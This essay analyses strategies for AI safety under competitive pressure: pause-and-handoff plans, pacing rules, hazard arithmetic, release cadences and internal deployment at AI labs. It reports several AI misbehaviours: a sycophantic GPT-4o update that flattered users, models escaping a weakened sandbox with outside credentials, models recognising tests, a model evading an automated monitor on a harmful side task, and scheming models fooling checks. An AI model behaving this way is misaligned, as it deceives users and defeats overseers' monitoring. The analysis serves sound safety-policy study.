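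During the pause, researchers try to find out whether the models are scheming. They can stage opportunities for a model to misbehave, offer it rewards for revealing misaligned aims, examine its internals and retrain it based on the results. They also try to improve its judgement on questions that no quick experiment can settle, such as whether an argument for a successor's safety is sound. They use some of the models' labour to gain more time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement or showing governments the dangers.

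The main argument for an early handoff is speed. Suppose the company has three months left and the remaining safety work would take people 25 years. The work then has to go 100 times as fast as people could do it. If having people check everything limits the speed-up to tenfold, the company completes only two and a half years' worth. Handing over to the first models that are good enough also has a safety advantage, since weaker models are less able to fool the tests than stronger ones. If the company checks for too long, its models may no longer be able to finish in time. It then has to train stronger models, which uses up more of the lead and leaves less time to test them.

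Nobody knows whether the work amounts to 25 years or two. If a tenfold speed-up were enough, people could keep checking, and an early handoff would be an unnecessary risk. The risk is large because after the handoff nobody is checking closely enough to catch a scheming model. Greenblatt and Larsen think takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of their plan, given so little time. They also expect real companies to do worse. A company would probably train its models past the sensible stopping point and never decide to hand over, and its staff would just lose track of what the models were doing.

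### Rules that could supply a year

A government could give every company in the country the same time to wait. The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the US government to do so:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing on outside customers.
- Minimum shares of computing, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the companies publish, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research.
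- A waiting period of perhaps nine months after training, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research.
- A limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which independent assessors would estimate.

The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the last, choosing only one of the two in the middle. It is confident that serious pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be worthwhile today.

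The first option does little for a one-shot plan, because the computing goes to customers, not safety research. Minimum shares do provide computing for safety research, but most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time late in the process, when haste is most dangerous and AI can contribute most to alignment. A risk limit allows this, because a company can move quickly while the danger is low and slow down as it rises.

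It also depends heavily on the assessors. Companies will press them for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could turn them against companies it dislikes. The example limit is lenient compared with American aviation rules, which, as the group points out, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In the group's worked example, from which Gan took his 75 per cent risk figure, a risk limit lowers the chance of AI takeover to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. American rules alone could gain a year or so at most.

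### How many months the work takes

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a year is enough. As in his model of the race, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, but here the developer has no rival to respond to and follows a rule. The rule caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. It also requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival has no chance to overtake.

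Gan separates the hazard of operating a model from the hazard of moving to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. His minimum time for the work follows from the first kind alone:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. This is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Let *S* be the stock of safety knowledge, measured so that it multiplies the hazard by e^(−*S*). To cut the hazard 57 times, *S* must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. A halving takes ln 2, or about 0.69, so the hazard has to halve about 5.8 times.
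3. With the usual 5 per cent of computing on safety research, *S* grows by 0.086 a month. Putting all the computing into safety research means 20 times as much of it, but learning speeds up only 2.74 times (0.5 + 0.5 × √20). Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half has diminishing returns. *S* then grows by 0.236 a month, which halves the hazard every 2.9 months.
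4. The work therefore takes at least 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.
5. The developer has 30 months: the 18 months of full-speed development plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 / 30), no plan can satisfy both parts of the rule.

The 17.2 months can include learning that takes place while the developer is building stronger models. A pure one-shot plan has to do the work before it builds the successor. As an illustration, suppose that all the learning happens in the contained design period, at Gan's fastest rate. Two and nine months are the two ends of Plan C, and 18 months falls within Plan B:

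| Contained design period | Hazard cut by a factor of | Final model's hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.82 | 94% |
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.76 | 83% |
| 9 months | 8.3 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 18 months | 69 | 0.04 | 4% |

Only the 18-month period gets below the ceiling. A year would cut the hazard by a factor of about 17, well short of the 57 needed. Because the halvings compound, going from nine months to 18 squares the reduction, so the later months of a long period contribute a great deal.

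Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces danger, so Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk limit would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. He treated that limit as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. He also set the ceiling so that a developer that slowed just enough to stay under it would use exactly 12 months of delay. If safety research were half as productive as he assumed, such a developer would need 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, 52.

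The 17.2-month minimum could just as well be too high. If a contained model made safety research ten times as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would fall to less than eight weeks, and even a Plan C company might have time.

### Learning first and building later

A year of delay can still be enough in Gan's scenario if safety research continues after the pause. Under this policy, which he calls learn-then-replay, the developer puts all its computing into safety research for the first 12 months and doesn't advance capability. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, one year late.

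Computing quadruples over the year, so starting late takes a smaller share of it. One eighth at the end of the year supports as much capability research as half would have at the start. The other seven eighths can go to safety research for the remaining 18 months.

This policy satisfies both parts of the rule as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At the productivity Gan assumes, the risk is 2 per cent.

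Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years, and 13 per cent of the value of the service over five years. The five-year figure is lower because most of the value comes in the later years, when models are much better and there is far more computing power.

If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version would be enough. The developer would learn for 7.5 months and then split its computing between capability research (21 per cent), safety research (40 per cent) and customers (39 per cent). Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of the value over five years, but still about half of the value in the first two years, and the risk would be 8 per cent. In both versions the computing keeps growing while nobody is paying for it, and the model leaves open how a company without a product would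 fund that growth.

Gan's developer pauses with its weakest model, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen would wait for a strong one. Gan tests the choice by moving a 12-month pause to different points on the full-speed path. In his main case it is best to pause at once, which leaves a 15 per cent risk. He then changes two assumptions in favour of waiting, so that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the path and half of what researchers learn on the first model no longer applies to the last. The best time to pause is then just over nine months in, but waiting until then only reduces the risk from 30 per cent to 27 per cent. In the main case, pausing from about month 17 onwards does harm, because the existing model is so dangerous that another month of operating it adds more risk than the research removes.

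Two features of Gan's model make a late pause look worse. First, an AI locked away in a laboratory is just as dangerous in the model as one on sale. If containment works, waiting with a strong AI is safer than Gan's figures imply. Second, the model's threefold gain in productivity is tiny compared with the hundredfold speed-up that an early handoff might require. Developers could narrow the disagreement about timing by starting now to measure how much more safety research gets done with a strong AI than with its predecessor.

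### Where the time runs out

In Gan's model, a developer that has to stop early keeps whatever protection it has built up. If it plans for 18 months and stops after nine, it still cuts the hazard more than eightfold. A real design project may not work this way, because half a design for a safe successor might be useless. A company that ran out of time would then have to choose between rushing to build something else and handing over to a model it had not finished testing.

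Because conceptual alignment research is hard to check, slow progress may be hard to recognise. The developer could use up most of its lead before finding out that it needed twice as long as planned. By then, a rival would be close enough that extending the design period would risk the rest of the lead.

The developer won't know exactly how close its competitors are. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead spans a factor of two. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, so an American competitor could catch up without anyone outside noticing. A company that expected to have nine months might have only four. If it plans for too short a lead, it gives up some of its best months, but if it plans for too long a lead, it loses the race while it is still designing the successor.

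Theft of the model could end the lead in a day. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman AI almost as soon as an American company had built it. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, adds that staying longer at a dangerous level of capability gives thieves more opportunity. Pausing earlier would mean having a model less worth stealing, but safety work at that stage accomplishes less.

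The developer therefore needs to fix security before the contained design period begins. The AI Futures Project even thinks that slowing capability research while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters.

### One decision to wait

The main advantage of the one-shot plan is that a developer has to decide to wait only once. Under the generational plan, it has to hold back before every release, with a launch date approaching and customers asking for the new model, and it could give in each time. A one-shot developer can decide years ahead, before anyone knows what a month of delay will cost, and then arrange its money, staff and security around a single long design period.

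This is an advantage if the danger lies in the number of decisions. But the company's leaders can change their minds partway through, and they will have a reason to reconsider every time a rival makes progress. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance each month that they call off the wait. A two-month wait then has a 90 per cent chance of running its full length, a nine-month wait 63 per cent and an 18-month wait 40 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing 18 months, the developer would have to keep the monthly chance below 0.6 per cent. If the risk accumulates month by month like this, one wait of 12 months is no easier to complete than four waits of three months.

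The pressure is also likely to grow. On Gan's figures, the seventh month of safety research lowers the final model's monthly chance of catastrophe by about 8 percentage points, the twelfth by just under 4 and the eighteenth by 1, while each month brings the rival closer. The leaders can therefore make a stronger case for stopping at month 12 than at month 7, and an even stronger one at month 17, even if 18 months was the right length to plan for. They will also have a powerful model that could be doing capability research.

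Greenblatt and Larsen consider a company that stays paused even as its rivals overtake it, and passes its safety findings to whoever ends up in front. They think this might look obviously right in hindsight but is quite unlikely to happen, because chief executives will want to stay ahead. So a company will probably pause only for as long as it keeps its lead.

A government has less to gain from an early release, so its decision is somewhat steadier. But the AI Futures Project defends domestic pacing partly by arguing that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, so under Plan B the government would always have a reason to reconsider. *AI 2040* is the most serious attempt to address this problem. Under the deal it describes, a government that decided to race again would risk losing the computing power it needed to do so.

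## The generational plan: alignment work between releases

A developer that follows the generational plan needs a few weeks of alignment work before every release, even when a rival has just launched something better. It does not have to hold off its rivals for nine months at a stretch. How much it can do in those weeks depends on the steps between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI described its steps in unusual detail in May 2025, after a release went wrong.

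### One turn of the cycle

The release was an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. Combined with the rest of the generational plan, a procedure like OpenAI's runs as follows:

1. The developer trains the model. It starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and has it imitate good answers, some by people and some by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, with several reward signals scoring the model's own answers. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
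2. Staff test the model. They run automated tests of its skills and personality, try to make it do harm, and spend a long time just talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
3. They correct what they find by changing the rewards or the training data, or by adding safeguards around the model. Then they test again.
4. The model reaches the release gate. In early 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch were mostly about malicious users. The company also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.
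5. A small number of customers try the new model, and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. If the results are good, everyone gets it.
6. The company looks for failures in everyday use and writes new tests for them.
7. The model goes to work on its successor, for example by writing training answers or grading the successor's output.

A developer can also release a model for some uses but not others. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it thought people could misuse the model's cybersecurity skills to do serious damage. So it had Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answer queries on some topics instead.

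### Why release an imperfect model

Defenders of the generational plan expect every release to have flaws. As long as no model is powerful enough to do irreversible damage, the developer can find them, patch or withdraw the model, and train the next one differently. The developer has also watched the public use every earlier model, whereas a one-shot developer has little besides its own tests to go on when it hands over.

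In its July 2026 account of the long-running model, OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, because test conditions never quite match real ones. Its staff wrote new tests and also found that their models were worse at remembering instructions on long jobs. Training for this helped the model stay aligned for longer. They also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, using the new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. This is a good example of what the plan is supposed to do, though OpenAI is the only source for it and had only several weeks of renewed use to report on.

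*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy by two outsiders who don't fully accept it. It explains why the steps between models should be small. If GPT-5 is to help align GPT-6, GPT-6 can't be too far ahead of it. Because the helper is always the older model, building it into a research assistant doesn't advance the frontier much. Like Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, the essay puts most value on time with strong models, so it could be worth reaching them sooner if this leaves more time to work with them. Holding a model back might not protect anyone, since a rival could release something similar a little later, and the public would then face a bigger jump. One reader replied that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology.

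Gradual releases also give other people time to prepare. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer whose team used successive Claude models to find security flaws in Firefox. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs. If Anthropic had not released the earlier models, attackers with access to a model as strong as the latest one would have had many more bugs to exploit.

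Frequent releases help pay for the next round of safety work and bring in a lot of feedback. In Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025), Scott White, who led the Claude.ai product, welcomes both the pace and the feedback it generates. But he was talking about improving the product, and customers can't report flaws they don't notice.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that releasing models step by step is helpful for now, given proper precautions, but objects to assuming that progress will stay smooth. Precautions that worked for one model may fail for the next. The same step could easily make failures far more dangerous, since the new abilities that defeat the precautions can also do more damage. Gradual release is therefore a good idea only if the developer also uses it to find out when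 to stop. OpenAI is less confident in its 2025 safety statement than its critics sometimes suggest. It says it believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but that this is not yet proven.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After monitoring it for two days, staff changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May.

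The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, and one added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the automated tests looked good and the customers who tried it early seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process included no test for it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Every metric favoured the update, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to add sycophancy tests, and said it would in future treat problems such as deception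 and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

OpenAI began the rollback three days after the rollout was complete, and the next model would face a test that this one had not. Defenders of the plan can cite both facts in its favor, but this failure was easy to recover from because anyone could notice the flattery in an ordinary conversation and OpenAI had an older version ready to restore. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might pass every check and give customers nothing to complain about.

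Customers were also a poor safeguard, because learning from use works much less well when people like what is bad for them. Those who tried the update before launch approved of it, and users' ratings had probably helped cause the problem.

### How often the cycle turns

Anthropic's release dates give some idea of the time between models. The smallest Claude models are in the Haiku tier, followed by Sonnet and Opus. In April 2026, Anthropic added a more powerful tier, Mythos. Fable belongs to the Mythos tier but has stricter safeguards so that Anthropic can sell it to the general public.

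| Release | Date | Days since the previous release | Days since the last model in its tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 | 125 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 87 (Sonnet), 444 (Opus) |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 75 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | 130 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 16 | 358 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 40 | 111 |
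| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 73 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 12 | 141 |
| Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | 7 April 2026 | 49 | First in its tier |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 9 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 42 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 63 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 21 | 133 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 | 57 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | 84 |
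| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 | 60 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 6 | 90 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | 9 | 357 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 33 | 69 |

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give the dates for Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the date for Fable 5.2. The date for Fable 5 comes from a timeline by ScriptByAI (2026). For Sonnet 5.5, the table uses the day Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks Anthropic's documentation, first recorded the model, so that date may be off by a day.

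Releases came 55 days apart on average between February and November 2025, and 27 days apart over the following year. But many of these gaps separate a large model from a smaller one of roughly the same generation. The average gap is 70 days within the Opus tier and 72 within the Mythos tier, so a generation lasts about ten weeks. Opus releases have been speeding up, however, from an average gap of 86 days for the first three to 53 for the last three.

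The gaps between releases limit how much a developer can learn from one model before releasing the next. After the GPT-4o rollout began, OpenAI took eight days to publish an explanation, and it was still adding the missing tests. Sonnet 5.5 came out six days after Opus 5.5, so customers' experience of the larger model can hardly have influenced the smaller one's training. The gaps don't measure how long anyone worked on a model, because a company can train and test several at once or hold back a finished one. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June 2026.

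Ten weeks is long enough to fix a problem like sycophancy, but deeper investigations can take longer. Tech Trenches reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. Anthropic made four releases in those eleven weeks.

### How long the tests last

Companies rarely publish how long their tests take, and the best-known figures came from people who spoke to the press. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet its May launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to examine OpenAI's new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into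 testing.

Those reports are now old, and both are about one company. The newer documents give more detail about who tested a model than about how long the testers had. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did METR and Frontier Design, but Help Net Security doesn't give the length of their tests. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes running about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 and having another AI model check them for misleading behaviour, but doesn't say how many days this took. With automation, a week of testing in 2026 may cover far more than a week did in 2024, but automation helps less with problems that someone has to discover before anyone can write a test for them.

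Anthropic also saves time by relying on its tests of larger models. It found that Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, and concluded that the less capable Sonnet 5.5 didn't either. For Haiku 5.5, it tested chemical and biological skills only by automated means, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models. This is sensible as long as the smaller model is weaker. It usually is, but Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic doesn't assume that a weaker model is better aligned, and it assessed the risk of misalignment separately for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

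### How the plan gives way by degrees

A generational plan can get steadily weaker while the company still carries out every step, whereas a one-shot plan fails visibly when the company's leaders call off the wait.

Testing time is the easiest thing to cut. If the fourth week of tests found nothing last time, three weeks will seem enough this time, especially with a launch date already set. Shorter testing will seem safe until a developer builds a model whose dangerous abilities take two months to find.

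Standards can slip in a similar way, because it is natural to judge a new model against the last one. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk, the risk of it behaving in ways Anthropic did not intend, as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic raised its general estimate of this risk from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain, and then released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the risk rated low. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change, and low may well be acceptable. But an outsider can't tell from the word "low" how much further the risk could rise before Anthropic stopped a launch.

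When time is limited, developers also tend to favour the problems that customers complain about. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says they are just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If so, the change does no harm. But customers notice when a model refuses their harmless requests and seldom learn that it answered someone else's harmful one, so the pressure from them is nearly always to loosen the safeguards. OpenAI also says that safety is harder to measure than skills such as mathematics, and therefore harder to improve by training.

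Even good test results can be difficult to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. A fall of that size in five months is what the generational plan is meant to produce. However, Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test.

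Progress is uneven too. In July 2026, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated audit of behaviour. Mythos 5.1, released in September, was better than Mythos 5 but, as Anthropic acknowledged, slightly worse than Opus 5. More capable models can also be harder to supervise. In one test, a model had to carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. When the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time, partly because Haiku often declined to try. A developer may have to improve its monitoring with every generation to stay as safe as before.

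Finally, a flaw in one model can get into the next. Anthropic trains its models partly on data that other models generated, and uses Claude models to grade some of its tests. If an older model can't recognise a mild form of flattery, it may pass the habit to its successor through training data and then fail to mark it down in tests. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which began with GPT-5.1 but became noticeable only when the company tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the habit to rewards it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality, and found that it had spread beyond that personality during later training. A tendency to hide mistakes could spread in the same way, and could take much longer to find because it is harder to spot than a mention of goblins.

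### How small risks add up

Even small lapses of these kinds can matter over many releases. Suppose, as an illustration, that testers overlook a serious flaw in two releases out of five, and that one overlooked flaw in 20 causes irreversible damage. Each release then carries a 2 per cent risk of an unrecoverable failure (0.4 × 0.05). If the risk per release is *p* and there are *n* releases, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For eight releases at 2 per cent, it is 15 per cent. At ten weeks per generation, eight releases take about a year and a half.

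Suppose competition halves the time between releases, so that there are 16 in the same period, and hurried testers miss a serious flaw in four releases out of five. The risk per release doubles to 4 per cent, and the overall risk rises to 48 per cent. Either change alone would raise the overall risk to 28 per cent. More frequent releases need not increase the overall risk, though. If each of the 16 models is a small enough advance to carry only a 1 per cent risk, the total is still 15 per cent.

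The calculation assumes that most flaws are recoverable. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, would count as an overlooked flaw but not as a failure. It also assumes that the releases are independent. If the same blind spot caused every failure, the releases would tend to be safe or unsafe together, and the total risk for the eight careful releases could be as low as 2 per cent. But a flaw that one model passes to the next makes later failures more likely than the calculation assumes.

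The simplest version also has the developer learning nothing. The next table shows the overall risk if the risk per release changes by a tenth each time:

| Risk per release | 8 releases, starting at 2% | 16 releases, starting at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth each time | 11% | 28% |
| Stays the same | 15% | 48% |
| Rises by a tenth each time | 21% | 78% |

Learning at this rate is plausible. Under Gan's assumptions about safety research, spending the usual 5 per cent of computing on it reduces a given model's hazard by a tenth in about 37 days, close to the average gap between Anthropic's releases. His figures are guesses too. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so fewer of its failures may be recoverable. If that effect outweighs the learning, the bottom row applies. In the hurried case, the last four of the 16 releases would then account for about two fifths of the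 cumulative hazard, and extra weeks of testing would help most just before those releases.

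## What models kept inside the company are used for

The people who build a new model are the first to use it. They may have it for months before customers do, and a release gate can't prevent anything that goes wrong in that time. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, also combines the one-shot and generational plans. The company sells its older or weaker models and learns from them, as in the generational plan, while it keeps its strongest model away from the public, as in the one-shot plan.

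### Four months of Mythos

Anthropic did this with Mythos in 2026. Amodei says the company held the model back from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use the model for up to two months, until selected organisations got Mythos Preview on 7 April. The public version, Fable 5, went on sale on 9 June. While it held Mythos back, Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

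Anthropic has continued to build models faster than it releases them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that were still unreleased when METR studied the company that autumn. Their training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. Delaying internal deployment is the more unusual step, because it means the company's own staff may also have to wait to use a model.

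A model that a company is not yet selling may be helping to build its next product instead of a safe successor. The months in which Anthropic held Mythos back may therefore not have been the contained design period they look like from outside. In that case, the company pulls further ahead while the public sees only its older models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to restrain each other.

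### Three uses for the same labour

A developer can divide a model's working time among safety research, capability research and customers. A model kept inside the company does little or no work for customers, so the developer mainly chooses between the two kinds of research.

How a company divides a model's labour between safety and capability research matters more than how long it keeps the model internal. A company that gives safety research a tenth of a model's labour for four months gets as much safety work as one that gives it all of the labour for 12 days. If the other nine tenths go to capability research, the first company also gets about 110 days' worth of help in building something more dangerous. At the 5 per cent of computing that Gan assumes for safety research, four months provide the equivalent of six days of full-time safety work.

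Some of the models' labour goes to problems outside AI research. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, using feedback from an automated evaluator to revise its designs without human input between rounds. Unreleased Claude models also helped to develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which protects data against quantum computers. A model could also do a good deal of AI research by improving designs against an automatic score, so it is reasonable to expect the same skill to be useful for capability research.

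### How much AI speeds up capability research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. The February figure was under 1 per cent, as Tech Trenches also notes. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the measure depends on Claude's judgement of its own work. The measure also covers all AI research and development, so a company could reach 26 per cent with almost any mix of safety and capability work.

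Even if the rating is right, it can explain only a modest gain in speed. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of the time people would have needed, and Claude does its part instantly. People still have to do the other 74 per cent, so research goes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from Claude helping people with the work they lead.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's reasoning went as follows:

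1. It took Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and included models the company had not released. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
2. It looked for other causes and was confident that faster growth in training computing was not one of them.
3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. By simple arithmetic, Anthropic would otherwise be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.
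4. It asked how the models helped. Anthropic's staff said they mostly used them as assistants, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the index. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was only 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Two further limitations are that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

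In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI made 55 per cent of the company's work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the rest, the company's work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

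METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily double the speed of the company.

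The doubling surprised some well-informed people. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

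### What outsiders can check

METR had access to data that no outsider had seen before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for others to go faster. He may well be right. In Gan's model, openness ends the race only if every developer publishes everything at once, and one company publishing alone would mostly help its rivals.

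Readers outside the company depend heavily on how it words its reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Few readers would have guessed from this how close the estimate was to 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

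A factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to how much AI is speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was METR's second disagreement with the company that year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. In both cases, Anthropic was using the models internally while outsiders debated their capabilities.

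### How much goes to safety

METR's doubling applies to capability. If safety research has not sped up too, each month of development now adds twice as much capability for the same amount of safety knowledge. Leike expected alignment research to gain more than capability research from the same help. Anthropic's figures neither confirm this nor rule it out. Amodei (2026) seems not to be counting on it, since he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capability gains must slow down for risk prevention to keep up.

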